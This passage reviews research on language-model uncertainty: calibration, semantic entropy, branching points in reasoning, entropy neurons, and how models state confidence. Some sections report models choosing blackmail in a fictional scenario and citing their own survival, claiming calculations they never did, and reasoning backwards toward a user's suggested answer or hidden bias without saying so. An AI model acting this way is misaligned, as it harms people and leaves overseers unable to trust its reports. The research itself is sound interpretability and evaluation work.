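It remains to say which corrections are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start making Paris answers less likely at the first token, before it has named any city. If every answer that begins with "It's" ends in Paris, the model should multiply the probability of "It's" by 0.64. If only half of them do, the factor should be 0.82. In general it is

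$$1-g+g\,e^{\tau}$$

where $g$ is the chance that an answer with this beginning will end up with the top meaning. (The model then rescales the results over all possible first tokens.) Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model needs only a small extra calculation at each token to make the correction, provided it can compute these chances.

The theory therefore requires that the model be able to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over the meanings. It doesn't have to identify the correct meaning. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation, where the result usually depends on steps the model has not yet written. The argument also assumes cross-entropy training, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training with rewards.

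The same reasoning may explain why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers care more about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on new images starts rising.

### Tests across models and answer styles

Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, one chosen to be hard, and two sets of maths problems. Each prompt contained five worked examples that led the model to answer in a short phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, step by step. They drew 50 answers to each question, used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence, and checked whether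 that answer was right.

| Model and answer style | Factual questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase or sentence | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Base, step by step | Not tested | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, step by step | Not tested | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

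Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model can get most of the hard questions wrong and still be calibrated if its answers to them vary enough. Calibration was also about the same whether the models answered in a phrase or a sentence, as the theory predicts, because having more ways to word an answer doesn't make its meaning harder to predict.

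One comparison suggests that the preference-training part of post-training harms calibration. The researchers tested a base model, Mistral-7B, and two models built from it. The model trained on example answers with the usual cross-entropy loss stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using direct preference optimisation, was badly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it holds the starting point fixed, unlike comparisons between different developers' models.

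Base models that reason step by step are underconfident partly because of how the test counts answers. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but its share of the attempts, which the test uses as the confidence, is only 60%. If that happens on most problems, the most common answers are right nearly 100% of the time, but the measured confidence is about 60%.

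The researchers also tested the condition directly. They added a small set of parameters to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained these parameters to predict the model's usual distribution of final answers straight from the question. This test requires only samples from the model, not correct answers. Where the added parameters failed to learn the distribution, as with step-by-step answers and the smallest model's full-sentence answers, the original model also tended to be poorly calibrated. The result fits the theory, but it rests on 15 combinations from one model family and one set of school maths problems.

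Müller and colleagues found more favourable results for post-trained models. They took 250 questions from each of seven science and maths collections, sampled ten long answers to each prompt, and found that answers on which the samples agreed were much more likely to be right. They describe this agreement as well calibrated, even for models whose letter probabilities had collapsed.

Differences in method may account for some of the gap. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the models to judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, and many wrong options may be easy to reject. Their main summary measure is also the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A model whose answers at 60%, 80% and 100% confidence were right 30%, 40% and 50% of the time would have a perfect correlation even though its confidence was twice its accuracy. For a post-trained model,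 agreement between samples is good evidence that one answer is more likely to be right than another, but the percentage needs to be checked against accuracy on questions of the same kind.

### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

Suppose an app computes a well-calibrated semantic confidence and declines to answer when it is low. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated 25,000 answers to see what this would cost. Three quarters of the answers were right, and the confidence scores were almost perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the app had to discard 52% of its right answers. For every 100 questions, that works out as follows:

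| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 36 | 5 |
| Withheld | 39 | 20 |

The app now answers only 41 questions, and about 12% of those answers are still wrong. Two thirds of the answers it withholds were right. Calibration can't prevent this, because the app has to either show or withhold all answers that have the same confidence, whether they are right or wrong.

Using this threshold instead of answering everything loses 39 right answers and avoids 20 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer does good, which may well be true for a question about a drug dose but probably isn't for a quiz question.

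Yona and colleagues found AUROC values of about 0.70 to 0.85 in published tests on realistic factual questions. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, the simulated app had to discard about 28% of its right answers, and this loss fell below 5% only when the AUROC was 0.95 or higher. The models tested are more than two years old, so these results do not establish how well the latest models separate right answers from wrong ones.

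AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers an app loses by filtering out wrong ones either. If most of a model's errors had very low confidence and the rest had the same confidence as right answers, an app could filter out the low-confidence errors while losing few right answers, but it couldn't separate the remaining errors from right answers. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers kept against wrong answers shown.

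They also cite results on questions about obscure facts. Most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the models that declined more often also gave fewer right answers. This is weaker evidence of a limit on discrimination, because how often a model declines also depends on what its developers rewarded. They propose keeping the doubtful answers but wording them to show the doubt, an aim they call faithful uncertainty.

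### Errors that repeat in every sample

Sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in all 50 samples when asked for the capital of Australia. Its semantic confidence is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0, the same values it would get if all 50 answers were correct. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such errors, which can come from misconceptions in the training text or from a systematic fault in reasoning. They still included these errors when calculating their AUROC of 0.790, which suggests that a large part of the tested models' mistakes were arbitrary errors, which vary between samples.

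A calibrated model can make confident errors as long as they are rare enough. If 1,000 answers all have a confidence of 0.98, about 20 should be wrong, and any confidence threshold that removes those 20 also removes the other 980. On some subjects, confident errors may be common. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, because their theory covers only questions that resemble the training text as a whole.

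More samples from the same model don't help with these errors, but other evidence might. Yona and colleagues argue that the remedy is to give models more knowledge. Others think a model's internal numbers may differ between true and false statements even when its answers don't separate the two, and that researchers need better ways to read those numbers. Yona and colleagues doubt this will work for rare facts, because existing methods transfer poorly to new kinds of question. Someone who needs to be sure about Australia's capital has to check a source outside the model.

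### Who decides that two answers match

Another language model usually groups the answers by meaning, and its decisions can change the result. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two of the three samples they print give 1 October 1998 and one gives only 1998. The two-way test put the full date and the year in separate groups because the first implies the second but not the reverse. The three samples therefore have a semantic entropy of 0.64 nats, although for most purposes they give the same answer.

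Yona and colleagues use a looser rule, under which two answers disagree only if they contradict each other. "1961" and "August 4, 1961" count as agreeing, which would fix the BSkyB case. But under this rule a vague answer could get high confidence while telling the user little, because it contradicts few other answers. "Some time in the twentieth century", for example, is compatible with every year from 1901 to 2000.

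Nakkiran and colleagues had a model shorten full-sentence answers before comparing them. They told it to keep only the most precise part of a place name, so "Seattle, Washington" became "Seattle". The same instruction would shorten both "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" to "Portland", and two different answers would count as the same one.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, question whether grouping answers by meaning is worth doing. Their method estimates entropy from the probabilities of the most likely complete answers, without considering their meaning. They tested both methods on five open models and three sets of factual questions. On two of the sets, TriviaQA and SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.72. Their method did better with every model on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84.

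Some of their choices may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. They produced the answers with a search that favors varied wordings, so the sample doesn't show how often the model would give each meaning in random draws. They also tuned their own method on about 100 questions for each model and question set. They marked an answer as right only if its score for word overlap with the reference was above 0.3, so "The capital of France is Paris", which scores 0.29 against the reference "Paris", counts as wrong. The comparison still shows that semantic entropy does not always score the 0.79 found in the original study.

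In *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) treat the interpretation of an answer as a source of uncertainty, along with the wording of the prompt and the random draws. Two people, or two judging models, can read the same reply differently. Herbold and Lemmerich therefore ask analysts to state which of the three sources they vary and what they count as the same answer. Asked for the date of a launch, a model might give the same year in 90% of its samples but the same day in only 50%. Both figures could be well calibrated, so a user who sees "90%" needs to know that it refers to the year.

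## A problem solved step by step

A model can give a date or a name in a few tokens, but it usually writes several lines of working for a maths problem, and it computes a new distribution before every token. Someone who could see all these distributions might hope to follow the reasoning as it happened. For example, a problem might ask how many posts there are in a straight 60-metre fence with a post every 5 metres, including one at each end. Dividing 60 by 5 gives 12 gaps, so the fence has 13 posts.

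### A confident ending to an uncertain solution

Suppose a model solves this problem 100 times with random draws, and 60 solutions end in 13 while 40 end in 12. Every solution divides 60 by 5 to get 12. The next word is "gaps" with probability 0.6 or "posts" with probability 0.4. After "12 gaps" the model adds one to get 13, and after "12 posts" it keeps 12 as the answer. In every solution, the number after "The answer is" has a probability of 0.99.

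That 0.99 is the probability of the answer given the question and the working. The probability given the question alone is an average over all the working the model might write:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\sum_{s}P(s\mid\text{question})\;P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},s)$$

Here $s$ is one version of the working. For the answer 13, the sum is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. The final distribution has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while the 60/40 split between the two answers has an entropy of 0.97 bits. An app that displayed the last probability would show 40 of every 100 users the answer 12 with 99% confidence.

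The probability of the final answer mostly measures whether that answer agrees with the text before it. Once the model has written "12 posts", almost any other number would contradict its working. The share of sampled solutions that reach each answer does show how the solutions are split, although Nakkiran and colleagues found that such shares are less well calibrated for step-by-step answers than for short ones.

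*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In one example, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. From that point, nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer. Confidence rose from about 40% at the first token to about 100% at the last.

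### Forcing a different token

To find such points, Bigelow and colleagues used a procedure that works like this:

1. Have the model write one solution, and record the most probable tokens at every position.
2. At each position, put in each alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, and let the model finish the solution 30 times.
3. Have a second model extract the final answers, and compute how likely each answer is after each token.

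In the fence example, forcing the model to write "posts" instead of "gaps" would change the usual answer from 13 to 12. Swapping "So" for "Therefore" at the start of a sentence would probably change nothing.

They applied this to 30 questions from each of seven tasks and looked for abrupt changes in the likely answer. They found at least one in 27% to 43% of the maths and knowledge questions, and in 63% of the puzzles about joining the last letters of four names. They found none in a simple task about coin flips. Some changes came at words that matter to the argument, like the actress's name, but others came at tokens that look trivial. In one school maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

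A long text gives a model many chances to pick an unlikely token. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that a randomly sampled solution would contain no token that greatly changed the likely outcome. It averaged 13% to 33%, depending on the task. The model they tested is now several generations old, and newer models that check their work may recover from more of their mistakes.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that starting a solution with "Okay," instead of "Let" or "To" can change the structure, length and accuracy of the reasoning on the same question. Someone who sees "Okay" at the top of a solution can't tell whether it affected the answer.

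The forced text has to be something the model might have written itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models in a fictional scenario where they could blackmail someone. Adding sentences that the researchers had written to express doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings taken from the model's own likely continuations had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The models often ignored the researchers' sentences or quickly overrode them, so a test that used only those sentences would have suggested that the written reasoning hardly mattered.

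### Branching points from entropy alone

Forcing tokens takes a lot of computation. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens for each solution they analysed. As a shortcut, much of the work since then has computed the entropy of the distribution at each position and treated the positions with the highest entropy as branching points.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens of reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on problems from an American mathematics competition. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model gave nearly all the probability to one option. The top fifth had an entropy above 0.672, close to the 0.69 of a fair coin (using natural logarithms). *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, with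 60% of tokens contributing almost nothing to the total entropy.

The researchers chose the one-fifth cut-off, so it does not mean that a fifth of all tokens are real decisions. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose", which connect one step to the next or introduce an assumption. The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings, bits of code and parts of formulas.

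To test whether these positions matter, Wang and colleagues changed the temperature separately for high-entropy tokens and for all others. Lowering it at high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could turn the text into nonsense, while a moderate increase at high-entropy tokens did no harm or even helped.

They also trained models by rewarding correct answers, but updated the parameters using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with normal training, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 8 to 11 points higher on the competition problems. Training on only the other 80% made the results markedly worse. High-entropy tokens are therefore important as a group, but neither experiment shows that any particular one is a turning point.

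### What an entropy map leaves out

An app could colour each word of a solution by its entropy. In the fence example, "gaps" would stand out, and a reader could see that the model nearly wrote something else. But a word can also stand out because it has several synonyms. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example where "company" and "company's" are both likely, which raises the entropy without affecting the argument. To avoid this problem, it uses entropy only to pick candidate tokens, then substitutes other tokens to see how the text continues.

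False alarms seem to be common. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified the tokens that state a plan or a change of strategy. Most of these had high entropy, but they made up less than 10% of high-entropy tokens. Many of the others came at points where the model could phrase a step or carry out a calculation in different ways.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the entropy at each position into parts. They divided the vocabulary into connectives and formatting on one side and everything else, which they call content, on the other:

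$$H = H_{\text{gate}} + s\,H_{\text{connective}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

Here $s$ is the total probability of all connectives and formatting tokens. $H_{\text{gate}}$ is the uncertainty about whether one of them comes next, $H_{\text{connective}}$ is the uncertainty about which one, and $H_{\text{content}}$ is the uncertainty among the other tokens.

Suppose the next token before the division in the fence problem is "So" (probability 0.25), "Thus" (0.25) or "Divide" (0.5). The total entropy is 1.5 bits. One bit comes from whether to write a connective and half a bit from which one. None comes from the content, because "Divide" is the only content option. At the later choice between "gaps" and "posts", the entropy is 0.97 bits, all of it from the content. A map of total entropy would mark the first position more strongly, though only the choice at the second affects the answer.

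In the maths-trained models tested, and in one trained on another model's reasoning, connectives and formatting were mainly responsible for 26% to 41% of the top fifth of tokens. Leaving connectives off the map wouldn't be safe either, because "Wait" may lead to a check that wouldn't follow "So". In the model trained on another's reasoning, the connective carried up to 0.81 nats of information about the next content word, slightly more than the outcome of a coin toss.

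Papamichalis and Ruane also used such scores to shorten solutions, then gave the shortened text back to the model and asked for the answer. At first, scores based on content beat raw improbability in all five comparisons. But between a quarter and a half of the accuracy came from places where the kept text already stated the answer. After they removed these, no method of scoring tokens beat keeping a random unbroken stretch of the text. The scores evidently did not pick out the words the rest of the solution depended on.

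A step with low entropy can still be wrong. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that some low-entropy tokens are overconfident errors. If a model wrongly wrote "12 posts" in all 100 solutions, the map would show nothing unusual at that error. Sampling likewise failed to expose a model that always named Sydney as Australia's capital.

Even a perfect map of the choices could show that "gaps" had a probability of 0.6 and that 13 depends on that choice, but not why the probability was 0.6. That depends on what happens inside the network before it computes the distribution.

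### Internal states that the output does not show

A network's internal numbers can represent distinctions that its next-token distribution leaves out. Researchers test for this by training small networks on sequences from an artificial process, so that they know what there is to represent. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit.

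An observer who knows the pattern but not where the sequence started has to work out from the digits which part comes next. The observer begins by giving each part a probability of 1/3, and then updates these probabilities, called a belief state, after every digit:

$$b'(j)=\frac{\sum_i b(i)\,P(x,j\mid i)}{\sum_k\sum_i b(i)\,P(x,k\mid i)}$$

Here $b(i)$ is the probability that part $i$ comes next, and $P(x,j\mid i)$ is the probability that part $i$ produces the digit $x$ and leads to part $j$.

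Suppose the digits so far are 1, 0. The 1 may have been the fixed 1, with a weight of 1/3, or a random digit that came out as 1, with a weight of 1/6. If it was the fixed 1, the next digit was random and had a 1/2 chance of being 0, which halves the weight to 1/6. If it was random, the fixed 0 was certain to follow, so the weight stays at 1/6. The two weights are equal, so the observer is evenly split over whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. If the digits are 0, 1 instead, they must be the fixed pair, so a random digit comes next.

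| Digits so far | What comes next | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | The random digit | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 50% | 75% |

The next-digit probabilities are the same in both rows. After 0, 1 the uncertainty comes from chance, like the toss of a fair coin, and after 1, 0 it comes from not knowing the position, like the uncertainty about the meaning of "kichwa". A network that kept only the 50/50 split would predict the digit after the next one badly, so training on next-token prediction favors keeping the two cases apart.

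Shai and colleagues trained small networks on two related processes and recorded the networks' internal numbers for every input. They then used linear regression, which predicts one set of numbers as a weighted sum of others, to estimate the ideal observer's probabilities from these internal numbers. For a process with three hidden states, the regression recovered the intricate pattern of possible beliefs from the last layer. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so it was not an artifact of the regression.

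The other process produces two random digits and then a digit that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-digit probabilities. The distances between the network's internal states closely followed the distances between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They followed the distances between next-digit predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The regression recovered the beliefs from all the layers together but not from the last layer, which produces the logits. So this network's output distribution left out distinctions that were present in earlier layers.

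These networks dealt with two or three tokens and a few hidden states. The regression shows only that the information is present, and the researchers did not test whether the networks use it to update their beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that a network's intermediate states follow a different pattern from the ideal beliefs and match them only at the end, so the observer's arithmetic doesn't describe each step of the network's computation.

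In later work, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a larger problem, with five hidden processes running at once. Tracking every combination of their states would take 242 dimensions (independent directions in the network's internal numbers), while tracking each process separately would take only 10. The networks ended up using about 10, which suggests how a model could keep track of many hidden facts in limited space.

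In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in ordinary-looking English. An existing language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its internal state in one of eight directions, which changed from time to time according to a known rule. Linear regression on a small new network trained on this text recovered an ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A comparison network trained on text with the same eight directions but a different switching rule reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the result came from recognising the current direction and a smaller part from predicting which was likely to come next.

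The same test is hard to run on a general language model because nobody knows the true hidden variables behind ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features arranged as beliefs would be. In 5 of the 13 candidate groups, the whole group predicted the next token better than its best single feature. Only one of those five also scored well when Levinson altered the model's internal state and checked whether the text changed as expected. That group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, so the case that large models hold belief states about everyday text is still weak.

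### Neurons that make the output more or less confident

Some neurons in a language model change how spread out its output probabilities are, with little effect on which token is most likely. Earlier researchers named them entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, explains how they work.

Before a language model computes its logits, it rescales its final list of numbers to a standard magnitude, a step called layer normalisation. Some directions in that list have almost no effect on the logits. An entropy neuron writes a large value in one of those directions, which increases the list's overall magnitude, so the rescaling shrinks everything else.

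Suppose the part of the list that matters has a length of 3, and an entropy neuron adds 4 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the total length becomes 5, so after rescaling all the logits are three fifths as large. If the logits of the top two tokens were 2 apart, they are now 1.2 apart, and their probabilities change from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.77 and 0.23. The ranking stays the same, and the effect is equivalent to raising the temperature to 5/3.

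Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing each neuron at its average value, once letting the rescaling change in response and once holding it constant. The two versions had similar effects for randomly chosen neurons, but for entropy neurons, much of the effect disappeared when the rescaling was held constant. They found such neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. For example, when a text begins to repeat itself, these neurons lower the probability the model assigns to the repetition continuing, which limits the penalty if it doesn't.

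Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, further tested this explanation by retraining versions of GPT-2 to work without layer normalisation. The entropy neurons became inactive, as expected if the explanation is correct. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, so changes in them probably don't explain why post-training makes models overconfident. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons also help control when a model copies from its prompt.

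A probability of 0.77 can therefore come from weak evidence for the top token, or from stronger evidence, which the network then scaled down. The output doesn't show which. Entropy neurons act on token probabilities, and when a model states its confidence in words, that figure may come from different internal signals.

### The model's own account of its steps

A user could ask the model how it got its answer instead of looking at the probabilities. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares such an explanation with the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified internal features that represent recognisable concepts and traced how these features influence each other and the output.

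To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit, which is 5. If the estimate is in the nineties, only 95 fits. When someone asks how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to learn to calculate them without such guidance. The probability of "95" doesn't show which method the model used, because it could be close to 1 with either.

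In that example the explanation came after the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, so it is more likely to be an accurate account of how the model got there. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 for a problem, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the researchers found the same step in its internal features. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. These are single examples, and the method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the missing calculation could have been in a part the method didn't capture. Tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work.

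Researchers can run a broader test by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave an open reasoning model multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested answer. For each, they picked a solution that reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

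They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of the solution, and let it finish 100 times. The more sentences they included, the more often it chose the wrong answer, and the rise was usually gradual. A solution could reach the wrong answer without any single sentence being an obvious mistake. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. The word "Wait" was 30% less common in the solutions written with a hint.

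The researchers selected solutions that didn't mention the hint, so the experiment can't show how often models leave it out. It does show that a solution can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The biased sentences affected the answer even after the hint was removed, so the written text was part of the process that produced the answer.

Conversely, a model can give a reason that had little effect. In the blackmail scenario, the models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. Macar and colleagues regenerated the text until this idea no longer appeared, and the share of solutions that ended in blackmail barely changed. Sentences that set out a plan for the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone who read only one solution would probably have named self-preservation as the motive.

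Models also reason without writing anything. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. That question takes two steps, but by late 2026 the strongest models were solving much harder problems without visible reasoning, and a growing part of their work left no written steps.

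### Written steps as partial evidence

Written reasoning can still reveal faults that don't show up in the final answer. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs in which AI agents worked on scientific tasks, such as identifying an unknown molecule. A language model labelled each step as, for instance, a hypothesis, a test or a change of mind, and marked which steps depended on which. In 68% of the records, an agent collected a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it proposed a hypothesis and never tested it. An agent that ignores its own measurements may still get the right answer, and a score based only on answers would count that as a success.

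These figures describe only what the agents wrote. An agent may have taken a result into account without mentioning it, and this explanation becomes more plausible as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A conclusion that contradicts a measurement is therefore better evidence of a fault than one that doesn't mention it. Some unused results may also have been harmless, since the rate was highest, at 82%, on routine tasks with a fixed procedure.

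In the same work, giving an agent one or two steps from an earlier success was enough to improve its results on a routine task such as predicting a material's properties, but on harder tasks it needed nearly the whole solution. Token probabilities were also lower on the harder tasks. The average log-probability per token was about −0.20 on routine tasks and −0.27 on harder ones, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.82 and 0.76. A gap of six percentage points between averages would be a poor guide to whether any one step is sound.

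Written steps are also useful because a reader can check them. Someone who doubts "12 posts" can draw a 10-metre fence with a post every 5 metres, count two gaps and three posts, and reject the step. This check works even if the written steps don't match the computation that led the model to 13.

Checking the steps helps much less when they are matters of judgement. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for the name, which suggested a different gender or ethnicity. The written reasoning almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity. A common stated reason for rejection was that the candidate had held a more senior job than the one on offer. That reason can be true and sensible every time it appears, so a reader checking one solution would find nothing to correct. Macar and colleagues could look for bias only because they had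 generated hundreds of solutions for each version of the name and compared how often each reason appeared.

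## A model that states its own confidence

A user can ask a model how sure it is. The model might answer "Canberra" and add "I'm 90% confident", even if its developer hides the token probabilities. For many of the strongest models in late 2026, outsiders can estimate a model's confidence only by asking for a figure or sampling many answers.

### Which models still return token probabilities

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings that request log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that setting, so developers can't get token probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, but they can return probabilities only for answers given without reasoning.

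Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude models. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the log-probability field in its responses empty.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini and later dropped them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature on Google's cloud platform and wrote that the model's reasoning "is no longer a black box". That was too strong, since a token's probability doesn't show why the model produced it. On Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. A reply confirmed that the 3 series no longer returns log-probabilities, by design. Another post, *Missing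 logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, points out that Google's newer programming interface also lacks the log-probability settings.

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can still compute every probability, so most research on stated confidence uses open models.

A stated confidence also has token probabilities. A model might give "90" a probability of 0.6 and "95" a probability of 0.3. The 0.6 is only the chance that the model writes "90", while the 90% is a claim about how likely the answer is to be correct. The token probabilities don't show what that claim is based on.

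### When a model works out its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested two hypotheses about when a model computes the confidence it states. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes a confidence only when the prompt asks for one, by going back to the question and the answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model automatically assesses its answer while producing it, then retrieves that assessment when asked for a confidence.

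They also compared two accounts of what the figure represents. It could be a readout of the token probabilities behind the answer, so a model that gave "Canberra" a high probability would report high confidence. Or it could come from a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question. Only a separate assessment would let a model detect a mistake it had already made, because a readout repeats the signal that produced the mistake.

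Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and a large set of trivia questions. Each prompt contained these parts in order:

1. a question and the model's own earlier answer
2. a line break
3. instructions to rate confidence with a phrase such as "almost certain", without written reasoning
4. a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating

The order matters because a language model's computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. At the line break, the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating, so any confidence signal there must have formed without the request.

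### Steering, patching, swapping and blocking

In the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found directions in the model's internal numbers that separate high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. They then shifted the numbers along such a direction at one position and one layer at a time. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or the one just before the answer. The just-in-time hypothesis predicts no effect at the line break, so the effect found there counts against it.

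In the patching experiment, they took answers with high ratings and replaced the model's internal numbers at the answer's tokens with an average from 100 other trials. The model could no longer assess its answer, and its rating dropped to the lowest level. They then restored the original numbers at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break brought back part of the rating, with the largest recovery at layer 25. Restoring the final colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. That recovery is less informative, because the model computes its output directly from the colon's last layer.

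The researchers tested whether the line break stores information about confidence or only the content of the answer, from which later layers work out a confidence. They took the internal numbers at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the line break after a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had smaller effects, so the line break must carry something about confidence that transfers from one question to another.

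The last experiment traced how the signal travels. Attention lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens, and researchers can block it between chosen positions. For this test, Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt in which they asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | About 10%, same as a control | None |
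| Final colon to line break | About 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Line break to answer | About 20% | 22 to 28 |

The results are consistent with a signal travelling from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon. But about four in five ratings stayed the same when the researchers blocked either part of that route. With the original prompt, blocking the second part had no effect, probably because the signal could travel through the hundred or more tokens between the line break and the colon. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism, but not the only one. They found a similar role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers.

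### What the figure adds to token probabilities

Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variance in the model's confidence ratings, while the internal numbers at the line break explained 38.0%. At least 28 percentage points therefore come from something the six measures don't capture, which suggests that stated confidence is more than a readout of token probabilities. The exact share depends on the method. In a separate analysis, the internal numbers at the line break explained about 75% of the variance, compared with about 20% for the token just before the answer.

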